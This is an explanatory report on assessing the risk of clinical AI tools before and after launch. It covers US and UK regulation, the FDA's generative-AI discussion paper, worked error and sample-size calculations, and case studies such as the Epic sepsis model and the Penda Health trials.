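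The example for most of these steps is an invented product, a tool that a company has built on a foundation model. The tool reads a patient's record and drafts a prescription, which a doctor then signs.

### Intended use and the device boundary

In its 2023 guidance *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software as a medical device*, the MHRA asks manufacturers to describe what the product does, which patients it is for, who will use it and where. A usable statement for the prescribing tool might be that it drafts prescriptions for adults with high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes or a urinary infection, for a general practitioner to check during a clinic visit. That statement excludes children, pregnant patients and use on hospital wards.

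Generative AI makes these limits harder to maintain. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a background paper for outside advisers, explains that a model's ability to take on new and varied tasks can blur the bounds of a device's intended use, which may make it difficult to classify the device or decide which rules apply. A foundation model may well attempt a prescription for a child if asked, so the assessor should find out whether the software refuses such requests or only the manual forbids them.

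US law treats a product as a device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016, Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four conditions, all of which the software has to meet:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
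- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports a health professional or gives that professional recommendations.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA revised its reading of these conditions in January 2026. It had previously expected software to offer a list of options. It now intends not to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency didn't define "clinically appropriate". It still holds that a professional may be unable to review a recommendation independently when a decision is time-critical, so software for such decisions generally remains a device. According to AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, a tool that predicts future cardiovascular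 risk from established data such as blood pressure and smoking history can fall outside the rules, but a tool that predicts an imminent event is a device.

The prescribing tool is close to this boundary. It may not be regulated if it suggests a drug and shows the doctor the guideline behind the suggestion, but sending the order to the pharmacy goes beyond recommending. The January guidance won't settle every such case because, as Covington points out, it doesn't address AI directly, and developers still don't know how the FDA will treat AI-generated prescription renewals.

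Congress's exclusion covers software for professionals, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers. Even so, MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots did not fall under the FDA's purview. Chatbot makers are careful about what they claim. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the service, which can use people's own health records, was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

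The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* argues that such a disclaimer shouldn't decide whether a chatbot is a medical device, because the FDA can also infer intended use from a product's design and from how customers are known to use it. This reading of the law is reasonable, but the FDA has not acted on it. A patient can therefore get advice about chest pain from a chatbot that no device regulator has reviewed, while a company selling hospitals a tool for the same purpose might need authorisation.

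So the label "not a device" indicates who has checked a product (perhaps nobody), not how safe it is. An assessor should also read which function the FDA cleared before relying on a clearance, because accounts of what has been cleared can differ. The US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none enabled by generative AI. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies seek clearance, nonetheless cites an UpDoc product, cleared in December 2025, as one that uses a language model. It also describes the product as a conversation wrapped around a fixed protocol, which may explain the discrepancy.

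### Hazards, probabilities and controls

The ISO standard for device risk management, usually known by its number, 14971, requires the manufacturer to consider foreseeable misuse as well as correct use. For each hazard, the assessor traces a path to a patient. A partial list for the prescribing tool might look like this:

| Hazard | How it reaches a patient | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| The dose ignores poor kidney function | The doctor signs without checking the latest blood test | The drug builds up to a toxic level |
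| The draft leaves out a drug the patient still needs | The pharmacy dispenses the shorter list | An untreated condition gets worse |
| The tool invents an allergy | The doctor chooses a less effective antibiotic | The infection spreads |
| The supplier updates the foundation model | Drafts start to follow different dosing rules | Any of the above, in many clinics at once |

For each hazard, the assessor then calculates P1 × P2, as in the earlier dosing example. Suppose one prescription in 2,000 contains a wrong dose that the doctor signs and the patient takes, and one in 50 of those patients is injured. The probability of injury per prescription is 1/2,000 × 1/50, or 1 in 100,000. If doctors use the tool for 5 million prescriptions a year, the assessor should expect 50 injuries a year.

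That average can hide a subgroup at much higher risk. If half of the 2,500 wrong doses the tool would produce each year went to patients with kidney disease, who received only 2% of the prescriptions, those patients would get 1,250 wrong doses in 100,000 prescriptions, or one in 80. At the same one-in-50 chance of injury, 25 of them would be injured. That is a risk of 1 in 4,000 per prescription, 25 times the average. Their actual risk would probably be higher still, because a wrong dose is more dangerous to somebody whose kidneys can't clear the drug.

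Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer should make the design safer if it can, then add protective measures, and only then rely on warnings and training. For the prescribing tool, a safer design might restrict it to drugs with a wide margin between an effective and a toxic dose. A protective measure might be ordinary software that blocks any dose above a fixed limit for the patient's weight and kidney function. If that limit stopped 60% of the wrong doses, the expected number of injuries would fall from 50 to 20 a year.

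A pharmacist who caught half of the remaining errors would reduce the number of injuries from 20 to 10. But people and software often catch the same errors. The dose limit would already have removed the most obvious mistakes, and if the pharmacist caught only a tenth of the subtler ones, there would still be 18 injuries. Controls can also introduce hazards. A fixed limit will sometimes delay treatment by blocking a high dose that a patient needs, and the assessor has to add that delay to the list of hazards.

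All of these figures need evidence, and measuring rare errors takes many cases. If reviewers check 1,000 drafts and find no wrong doses, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 (at 95% confidence), six times the rate in the example. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 2,000 takes about 6,000 drafts with no errors. A tool with a true rate of exactly 1 in 2,000 would average three errors in a test of that size, so the developer would need either a better tool or a larger test.

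### The FDA's two-axis grid

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, with 26 questions for the public. The FDA's introductory web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and that it doesn't address whether the agency would need new legal powers. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Hospitals can draw on the paper in the meantime.

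The FDA proposes to judge each function of a product on two axes, with risk rising along both. The horizontal axis shows what the function does and how independently. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on this axis: providing information that doesn't direct anyone to act, providing information that does, acting under a health professional's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The vertical axis shows how serious the consequences could be, from limited to severe, if somebody relied on a wrong output.

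Risk depends on the clinical task as well as on whether the tool acts autonomously or only provides information. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without supervision carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke without supervision. Innolitics reports that the FDA gave a low position on the grid to advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy, and a high position to advice about adjusting insulin or whether chest pain warrants a trip to the emergency department.

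Three tools show how the placement works in practice. The placements are illustrative.

| Tool | What it does | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A score that shows a doctor a patient's long-term risk of heart disease | Informs without directing | Towards the limited end, since the doctor has time and other evidence |
| A chatbot that tells patients whether their chest pain needs emergency care | Directs action | Severe, since a patient may stay at home during a heart attack |
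| The prescribing tool, with a doctor's signature on every draft | Acts under supervision | In the middle for most blood pressure drugs, higher for insulin |

The heart-disease score, which resembles the FDA's own example of non-directive information, might not be a device under the January guidance if its maker offers it only to professionals. The chatbot more clearly needs scrutiny. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree, and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an instruction less directive. A conversation can also move from general information to instructions, so the agency is considering whether to assess whole conversations. It would count both missed emergencies and false alarms as errors. A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would never miss a heart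 attack, but it would cause needless treatment and anxiety, and people would eventually stop believing it.

The FDA may also rate a function as riskier if its users can't check the output. Patients are one example, and generalists may be less able than specialists to notice a mistake. The same concern applies to software that measures something or processes a signal, even if it only reports a number.

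*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, with less human oversight corresponding to a higher probability of harm and worse consequences to greater severity. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because the activity axis mostly concerns whether somebody will stop a wrong output before it causes an injury and doesn't measure how often the output is wrong. Two prescribing tools with the same supervision would occupy the same position even if one made a hundred times as many errors. The grid can therefore help an assessor decide how much evidence to demand, but it can't replace the estimate of risk.

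The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One of the most detailed objections is in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby whose members include device makers and foundation model providers, supports the two axes in principle but objects that neither manufacturers nor FDA reviewers have a consistent basis for placing a product on them. The prescribing tool supports this objection, since one manufacturer could describe a draft awaiting a signature as action under supervision and another could call the same draft a recommendation.

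The Chamber also worries about sharp cutoffs, where a small difference in how someone describes a product leads to very different obligations and manufacturers design products to avoid stricter rules rather than to reduce risk. It wants requirements to rise gradually, and it objects to treating a tool as riskier just because patients use it. A tool that prepares questions for a future appointment is quite different from one that tells a patient to change a dose tonight.

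The complaint about unclear criteria is right, and worked examples from several branches of medicine would largely answer it. The worry about borders is partly premature because, as Covington notes, the FDA hasn't specified what evidence it would expect in each part of the grid, or how the grid relates to the existing Classes I, II and III for low-, moderate- and high-risk devices. But borders will be hard to avoid eventually, since a manufacturer needs a yes or no answer on whether it has to run a clinical trial.

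The case for the grid is that the alternatives are worse. A rule based on whether a product contains a language model would treat the poison ivy advice and the stroke treatment alike, and one based on the manufacturer's label would reward manufacturers for adding disclaimers. With two axes, a hospital can at least ask a supplier to defend two specific judgements and see what would change them. For example, if doctors started signing the prescribing tool's drafts in batches of fifty, the tool would move towards autonomous action on the grid, even though its software hadn't changed.

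### Benchmarks, clinical confirmation and what can wait

Regulators have usually tested software on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA thinks the range of both may be too large for this to be practical with generative AI. Medical schools have a similar problem, since they can't test a doctor on every patient the doctor will meet. The FDA therefore proposes a **competency assessment** loosely modelled on how doctors qualify, with **benchmarking** in place of exams and **clinical confirmation** in place of supervised practice.

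Benchmarking puts the product through standard tests without patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, and a manufacturer would select those that suit the intended use. The safety tests cover whether the product recognises an emergency, stays within its scope when a user tries to push it further, and indicates uncertainty. Tests of clinical proficiency cover medical knowledge, information gathering, calculation and communication. Others check whether answers remain consistent when a question is rephrased, and whether the product works equally well for people with different accents or levels of literacy. For agents, the FDA would add tests of planning, recognising errors in other software, and pausing for human approval before an irreversible step.

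The manufacturer would test the finished product, not just the foundation model underneath it, because, according to the law firm WSGR, prompts, retrieved documents, safeguards and the user interface can all change how the product behaves. A supplier therefore can't answer a hospital's questions about the product with the foundation model's exam scores.

Another weakness of public benchmarks is that the foundation model may have seen the test questions during training. The FDA asks whether qualified third parties could keep test data secret to prevent this. It also wants manufacturers to set their methods and pass marks in advance, and to use graders who are independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. The grader may be a language model, but the same expectation of independence would apply.

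For clinical confirmation, the FDA describes five approaches, in increasing order of rigour and patient exposure:

1. The manufacturer runs the product on past patients' data.
2. A clinic runs it alongside normal care but hides the output from staff, which the FDA calls shadow deployment.
3. Actors play patients with set conditions.
4. Clinicians judge its output on real cases.
5. Researchers run a prospective study, in some cases a randomised trial.

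Not every product would need the last of these. The FDA also asks what to compare the product with. Options include a panel of qualified clinicians, typical clinicians in ordinary practice, and the care patients would get without the product, which might be a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. If a doctor will use the product, the test may need to assess the doctor and the product together.

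The Chamber dislikes the word "competency" because it suggests general, human-like ability, and would prefer tests of specific tasks under defined conditions. Its point about language is fair but makes little practical difference, since the FDA already intends to match the tests to the product's intended use. Lenz raises a more basic problem, which is that a pass mark should come from the product's design requirements, and the FDA doesn't discuss how to write those for a product whose outputs vary.

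In its most consequential proposal, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before launch in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, through repeat benchmarking, clinicians' reviews of real outputs and checks for declining performance. Innolitics strongly favours this exchange, arguing that a pre-launch study captures one version of a product at one moment and can bankrupt a small company. The consultancy has an interest in the answer because it sells services to those companies, but it is right that no pre-launch test can cover later updates to the model.

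The harm from this exchange depends on how quickly monitoring finds a problem. Suppose the FDA let the maker of the prescribing tool test 1,500 drafts instead of 6,000. If the smaller test found no errors, it would rule out only error rates above about 1 in 500. If the true rate were that high, the tool would injure 200 people a year instead of 50, so each month of delay in noticing would mean 12 or 13 more injuries. That might be tolerable for a tool that offered a large benefit to patients with no other care, but it would be much harder to justify for one that only saved doctors some typing. Lenz adds that the FDA has suggested this kind of exchange for other devices but, in Lenz's experience, has been reluctant to go through with it.

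The company selling the product may also know little about the foundation model inside it. To address this, the FDA has suggested a voluntary **master file**. The model's developer would send the agency confidential information, and device makers could refer to it, with permission, in their own applications. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compared this to the drug industry, where the maker of a gel capsule can give its recipe to the FDA without showing it to the drug company. According to Hall Render, the file might cover the model's architecture, the origins of its training data, known failures, results for different patient groups, and commitments about updates.

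A master file would not count as approval of the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe. The list also has no item on help with weapons or loss of human control, so even a complete file would not cover those concerns from the catastrophic framing. Filing would be voluntary, so its value depends on whether developers take part, and the FDA acknowledges that they have limited incentive to disclose. A hospital can ask for some of the same information in its contract, especially notice before the model changes.

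Responsibility is also disputed. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for these products' safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The argument is strong for faults inside the product but weaker for faults that arise from local conditions, such as blood test results that reach a clinic a day late, because only the clinic can see those.

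The MHRA has put more emphasis on trying products out with the regulator present. In its AI Airlock programme, which began in 2024, manufacturers, the regulator and the health service examine the evidence for a small number of AI products before the MHRA writes general rules. Participants can study closely how a product fits into a ward, but the lessons may not apply to hundreds of products that never went through the programme. In 2025 the agency also set up a national commission to advise on regulating AI in healthcare. US and UK officials discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI at an industry conference in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

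### Why accuracy in the laboratory is not enough

The Epic sepsis tool is the best-known failure of laboratory testing. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) checked the tool against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the tool gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the value at Michigan was 0.63.

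The important measure for staff was how often an alert was right. This depends on the tool's **sensitivity** (the share of patients with sepsis whom it flags), its **specificity** (the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag), and the **base rate** (the share of all patients who have sepsis). At the alert threshold that Wong and colleagues studied, sensitivity was 33% and specificity was 83%. The base rate was about 6.6%.

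So in 1,000 hospital stays, 66 patients have sepsis and the tool flags 22 of them. It also wrongly flags 17% of the 934 patients without sepsis, or 159. That makes 181 alerts, of which 22 are right, so the **positive predictive value** is 12%. Staff would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and the tool would still miss 44 patients who have it.

The same tool would look very different in another hospital, even if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same:

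| Base rate of sepsis | True alerts per 1,000 stays | False alerts per 1,000 stays | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 168 | 2% |
| 6.6% (Michigan) | 22 | 159 | 12% |
| 30% | 99 | 119 | 45% |

Even if the tool had flagged every patient with sepsis at Michigan, there would still have been 159 false alerts beside the 66 true ones, and only 29% of alerts would have been right. An assessor should therefore ask the supplier for sensitivity and specificity at the threshold the hospital will use, then do this calculation with the hospital's own base rate.

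In 2022, Epic overhauled the tool to rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics and recommended that hospitals train the new version on their own patients. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, later evaluated the original version on 77,582 hospital stays. Its AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the formal criteria for sepsis, but fell to 0.47 when they excluded predictions made after clinicians had begun to test for sepsis or treat it. The tool had been useful mainly for identifying patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis.

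The regulatory position has changed too. In 2024 the FDA authorised an AI sepsis diagnostic from another company, Prenosis, and its view of time-critical software makes it hard to argue that a new sepsis alert isn't a device. Hospitals still need to check a tool on their own patients, because authorisation doesn't determine how common sepsis is among them.

Language models raise a similar problem, because good exam results don't guarantee safe advice. *First, Do NOHARM* (Wu et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark built from 100 real cases in which primary care doctors had consulted specialists. Experts rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or stopping a drug, for how much each would help or harm the patient. The researchers tested 31 language models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The models' advice could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of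 cases, depending on the model.

About 77% of the errors were omissions, where a model failed to recommend something the patient needed. A busy doctor can easily miss these, because a draft that leaves out a blood test still looks complete. An assessor who only checks whether each recommendation is correct will miss them too. Scores on the benchmark correlated only moderately (0.61 to 0.64) with scores on existing tests of AI and medical knowledge, so a hospital that picked a model by its exam results could pick a less safe one.

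Yet the best models were 9.7 percentage points safer than the generalist doctors who attempted the same cases, which weakens the case for rejecting a tool simply because it makes dangerous mistakes. Developers have since released considerably stronger models, so the percentages are out of date. The method remains useful, and a hospital could apply it to current products by having its own specialists list the actions a good answer must include.

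NOHARM tests a model's advice but not what people do with it. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios and said what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally turn to at home. When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

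The model had the relevant knowledge, but it got lost in the conversation because participants often left out important details and didn't always recognise or adopt a correct suggestion. Bean and colleagues also repeated the test with simulated patients, which failed to predict the results with real people. The FDA is considering virtual patients as a way to automate testing, but on this evidence they can't stand in for the public when testing a chatbot for patients.

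All three models in that experiment are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Finding out requires repeating the experiment with current models and ordinary users, because higher scores on medical exams won't answer the question.

### Judging the remaining risk

Once the controls are in place and the evidence is collected, the assessor compares the remaining risk with limits that the manufacturer or hospital set beforehand. Setting them afterwards makes it too easy to choose limits that the tool already meets. Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer considers the remaining risk from each hazard and then from all of them together, because risks that are acceptable individually may be unacceptable in combination. If a risk exceeds its limit and no further control is practicable, the manufacturer has to show that the medical benefit outweighs it.

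Whether a hospital should introduce the tool can depend on how it compares with existing care. Suppose the dose limit and the pharmacist reduce the prescribing tool's injuries to 10 a year, while doctors working without it would injure 30 patients over the same 5 million prescriptions. Introducing the tool would prevent 20 injuries a year. If doctors alone would injure only five patients, the tool would cause five more injuries a year, and the hospital would need some other benefit to justify it. The hospital should also compare results for each group of patients, since a tool that is safer on average could still be more dangerous for people with kidney disease.

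There will often be too little evidence to show whether the tool is within the limit. Before deciding whether to accept the tool, the hospital can run it in shadow deployment until reviewers have checked enough drafts, or it can narrow the intended use, for instance by excluding patients with kidney disease, and repeat the assessment for the remaining patients.

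## Checking clinical AI once it is in use

A clinical AI tool can pass every test before launch and still become unsafe later, because those tests covered one version of the software, one group of patients and one way of working. **Postmarket monitoring** means tracking how a medical product performs after it goes on sale. With clinical AI, many signs of trouble appear only in records that nobody routinely checks, so an assessor has to decide in advance who will check them and what they will count.

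### What can change, and who would notice

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a tool can stop fitting its patients. In **covariate shift**, the mix of patients changes, as when doctors use a tool developed on obese younger men for older men who are not obese. In **concept drift**, the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changes. For example, a new treatment might make a bad outcome much less likely for patients with a once-alarming test result.

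The foundation model may also change, and so may the staff. The prescribing tool from the previous section could run into all of these problems:

| What changes | Sign of trouble | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or medical practice | Doctors correct more of the doses, especially for one group of patients | The clinic, if it records corrections |
| The foundation model | The same test records produce different drafts | The manufacturer, or a clinic that keeps a fixed set of test records |
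| Doctors' trust in the tool | Doctors sign drafts within seconds, including wrong ones | The clinic, from the software's logs |
| Doctors' own skill | Prescriptions written without the tool contain more mistakes than they used to | The clinic, if it reviews those prescriptions separately |

An individual doctor is badly placed to notice any of these. Sánchez (2026) makes this point about the Epic sepsis tool in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning. Hundreds of US hospitals used the tool before anyone evaluated it independently, and clinicians who saw one alert at a time couldn't judge its accuracy across thousands of patients.

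### Monitoring inside a hospital

**Local validation** means running the tool on the hospital's own recent patients and comparing its outputs with what happened to them. The hospital should do this before launch, at fixed intervals afterward, and after any change to the software or the ward's routine. Rerunning the same set of old cases each time helps identify the cause of a change. If the answers to those cases change, the software has probably changed. If they are stable but results on new patients get worse, the patients or the practice have probably changed. A generative tool may answer the same case differently on different days, so the hospital first has to learn how much variation is normal.

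Silent running, or shadow deployment, is useful after launch as well as before. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, to check clinicians' notes during a visit. The tool shows green for no concern, yellow for a moderate one and red for a serious one. Penda gave it to half its clinicians and ran it silently for the rest, recording the alerts they would have seen (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*).

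After a month, the clinicians who could see the alerts were leaving only slightly fewer red problems unresolved than those who couldn't. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound, which meant that staff were ignoring good advice. It responded by coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with their colleagues. Penda's staff also watched clinicians at work and found that the tool had become slow because so many people were using it at once, a problem that no test before launch had revealed.

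The hospital also has to track outcomes separately for each group of patients. The standard example is a 2019 audit by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care. Sánchez recounts that they had data on 49,618 primary care patients at one academic hospital, 6,079 of them Black. The algorithm used health spending as a stand-in for illness. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much help Black patients needed. In a simulation, replacing spending with a direct measure of illness raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

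The algorithm accurately predicted spending, as its makers intended, so a hospital that compared predicted with actual spending would have passed it. The fault appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with how ill people were. Checks should therefore track an outcome that matters to patients, which may differ from the one the tool predicts.

The 46.5% figure comes from a simulation, not from a hospital that corrected a live tool. Babic and colleagues report that the US health department later finalised a rule requiring something like a nutrition label for predictive tools in certified health software. A label can show a hospital which groups the developer tested, but it can't replace local validation.

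### Changes agreed in advance

The FDA lets a device maker describe future changes when it first applies, in a **predetermined change control plan**. If makers had to apply again for every software update, they would update rarely, even when an update made the device safer. The current final guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, an earlier version asked for the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact.

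For the prescribing tool, the plan might allow the manufacturer to adopt a newer version of the same foundation model. The method might be to rerun the 6,000-draft test before release, with one error limit for all patients and another for those with kidney disease. The impact assessment would cover new hazards, such as a model that makes fewer dosing errors but leaves out more drugs.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Other changes still need a new application. Offering the prescribing tool for children would almost certainly need one, because it changes the intended use.

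This arrangement is weak because the device maker writes the plan, but another company may control the foundation model. If that company alters or retires the model at short notice, the device maker may not have time to run the promised tests. Hospitals should ask to see the plan and to be told when each change goes live, so that they can trace a rise in errors to the update that caused it.

### Incident reports and recalls

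US rules require manufacturers and hospitals to report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. The reports go into an FDA database called MAUDE. Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023 and concluded that the reporting system is inadequate for assessing these devices' safety.

More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices, and most were about either a machine that identifies microbes or a home glucose monitor. The makers of these two products may have been more diligent about reporting, so the products weren't necessarily the most dangerous. The database doesn't record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a rate from the reports. Every report lacked the location of the event, 73% didn't show whether the reporter was a health professional, and 32% had no date. Two reports recorded deaths,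 but neither description suggested that the device was responsible.

More complete forms would only partly help, because the database records individual events and many AI faults show up only across a group of patients. Suppose a device predicts an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, but only 30 have it. The device is badly wrong, yet no single prediction counts as a malfunction, because an 80% chance allows for a healthy patient. Drift and higher error rates in one group of patients go unreported for the same reason. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report quarterly on changes in training data, patients and performance, which would suit these faults much better.

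Recalls are a later and more serious sign. Of the 903 devices studied in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 43 had been recalled by August 2024, a median of 458 days after authorisation. A fault present from the start that injured 50 patients a year would injure about 63 in that time.

Ren and colleagues also searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries for earlier warnings. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no report in either source. They matched records by device and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some reports, but a hospital can't treat a lack of reports as proof of safety. For the recalled devices that did have reports, the most common problems concerned how people used the device, ahead of software faults and wrong outputs.

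The evidence that better testing prevents recalls is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices with no clinical study and 2.6% of devices with one. But the paper's main comparison after adjusting for other differences was for devices with missing study information. Their recall rate was 39% higher, with a 95% interval from 16% lower to 252% higher.

### How many cases it takes to see a rare harm

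Suppose that 1 in 1,000 patients suffered a certain injury before a hospital introduced a tool, and that the tool raises this to 2 in 1,000. The number of cases needed to detect the rise depends on the old rate, *p*₀, and the new rate, *p*₁:

*n* = [1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, counting apparent rises and falls, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. With rates of 0.001 and 0.002, the required sample is about 9,900 cases. A small hospital that uses the tool 2,000 times a year would need five years to collect them, and by then about ten additional patients would have been injured. The manufacturer would probably have updated the software several times, so the hospital would be averaging results from different versions of the tool.

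| Rise in injuries per 1,000 cases | Cases needed | Time at 2,000 cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| From 10 to 20 | 980 | 6 months |
| From 1 to 2 | 9,900 | 5 years |
| From 1 to 1.5 | 35,700 | 18 years |
| From 0.1 to 0.2 | 99,000 | 50 years |

These figures apply only if the hospital knows its old rate exactly. If it has to compare patients treated with and without the tool, it needs about 23,500 patients in each group to detect a rise from 1 to 2.

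Pooling data from many hospitals makes rare harms much quicker to detect. The prescribing tool was expected to injure 1 patient per 100,000 prescriptions, and detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 990,000 prescriptions. Doctors write 5 million prescriptions with the tool each year, so detection would take about ten weeks if the manufacturer heard about every injury, but two years if it heard about only one in ten. The gaps in MAUDE matter so much because a small hospital depends on other people's reports to learn about rare harms.

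A group of clinics could count errors instead of injuries. One prescription in 2,000 contained a wrong dose that reached the patient, and a doubling of that rate can be detected with only about 20,000 prescriptions. Ten clinics that each write 2,000 prescriptions a year would reach that number in a year. They would have to review the prescriptions thoroughly, and they would be assuming that the new errors are about as dangerous as the old ones.

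### The Penda trials

Penda's tool shows how hard it is to turn fewer errors into healthier patients. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 of these visits without knowing which group they came from. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study, chose the panel and supplied several of the authors.

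A mostly different team, including three of the same authors, then ran a formal randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in Nature Medicine in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and analysed data from 9,347 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included death and unresolved symptoms. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians didn't.

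After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported the adjusted figure as a "23% decrease in treatment failures", which could lead readers to think that treatment failed for fewer patients in the AI group.

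The trial did find that reviewers were more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. The tool cost about four cents per patient. Reviewers attributed no harm to it, although Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms. The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit; Bilal Mateen, one of its authors, told Michigan Public that doing so would take about 139,000 people. The tool seems to improve clinicians' decisions, but it is unclear whether it improves patients' health within two weeks.

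### Too much trust, and too little

**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, far more often than a real product's would be. The experiment therefore shows that radiologists are vulnerable to automation bias, but not how often it occurs in a clinic.

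A missing alert can mislead people as well. In a small study of ten British breast-screening readers, the readers' median sensitivity on cancers the AI had missed was 71% when they read alone and 39% when they used the AI.

Training may not prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan that compared doctors who received error-free AI advice with doctors who received some deliberately wrong advice. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to Sánchez, but the wrong advice still impaired the reasoning of those who received it. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a summary of a talk, reports a loss of 14 percentage points relative to unassisted physicians. But the trial's comparison group received correct AI advice, which may have improved their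 results and accounted for part of the gap.

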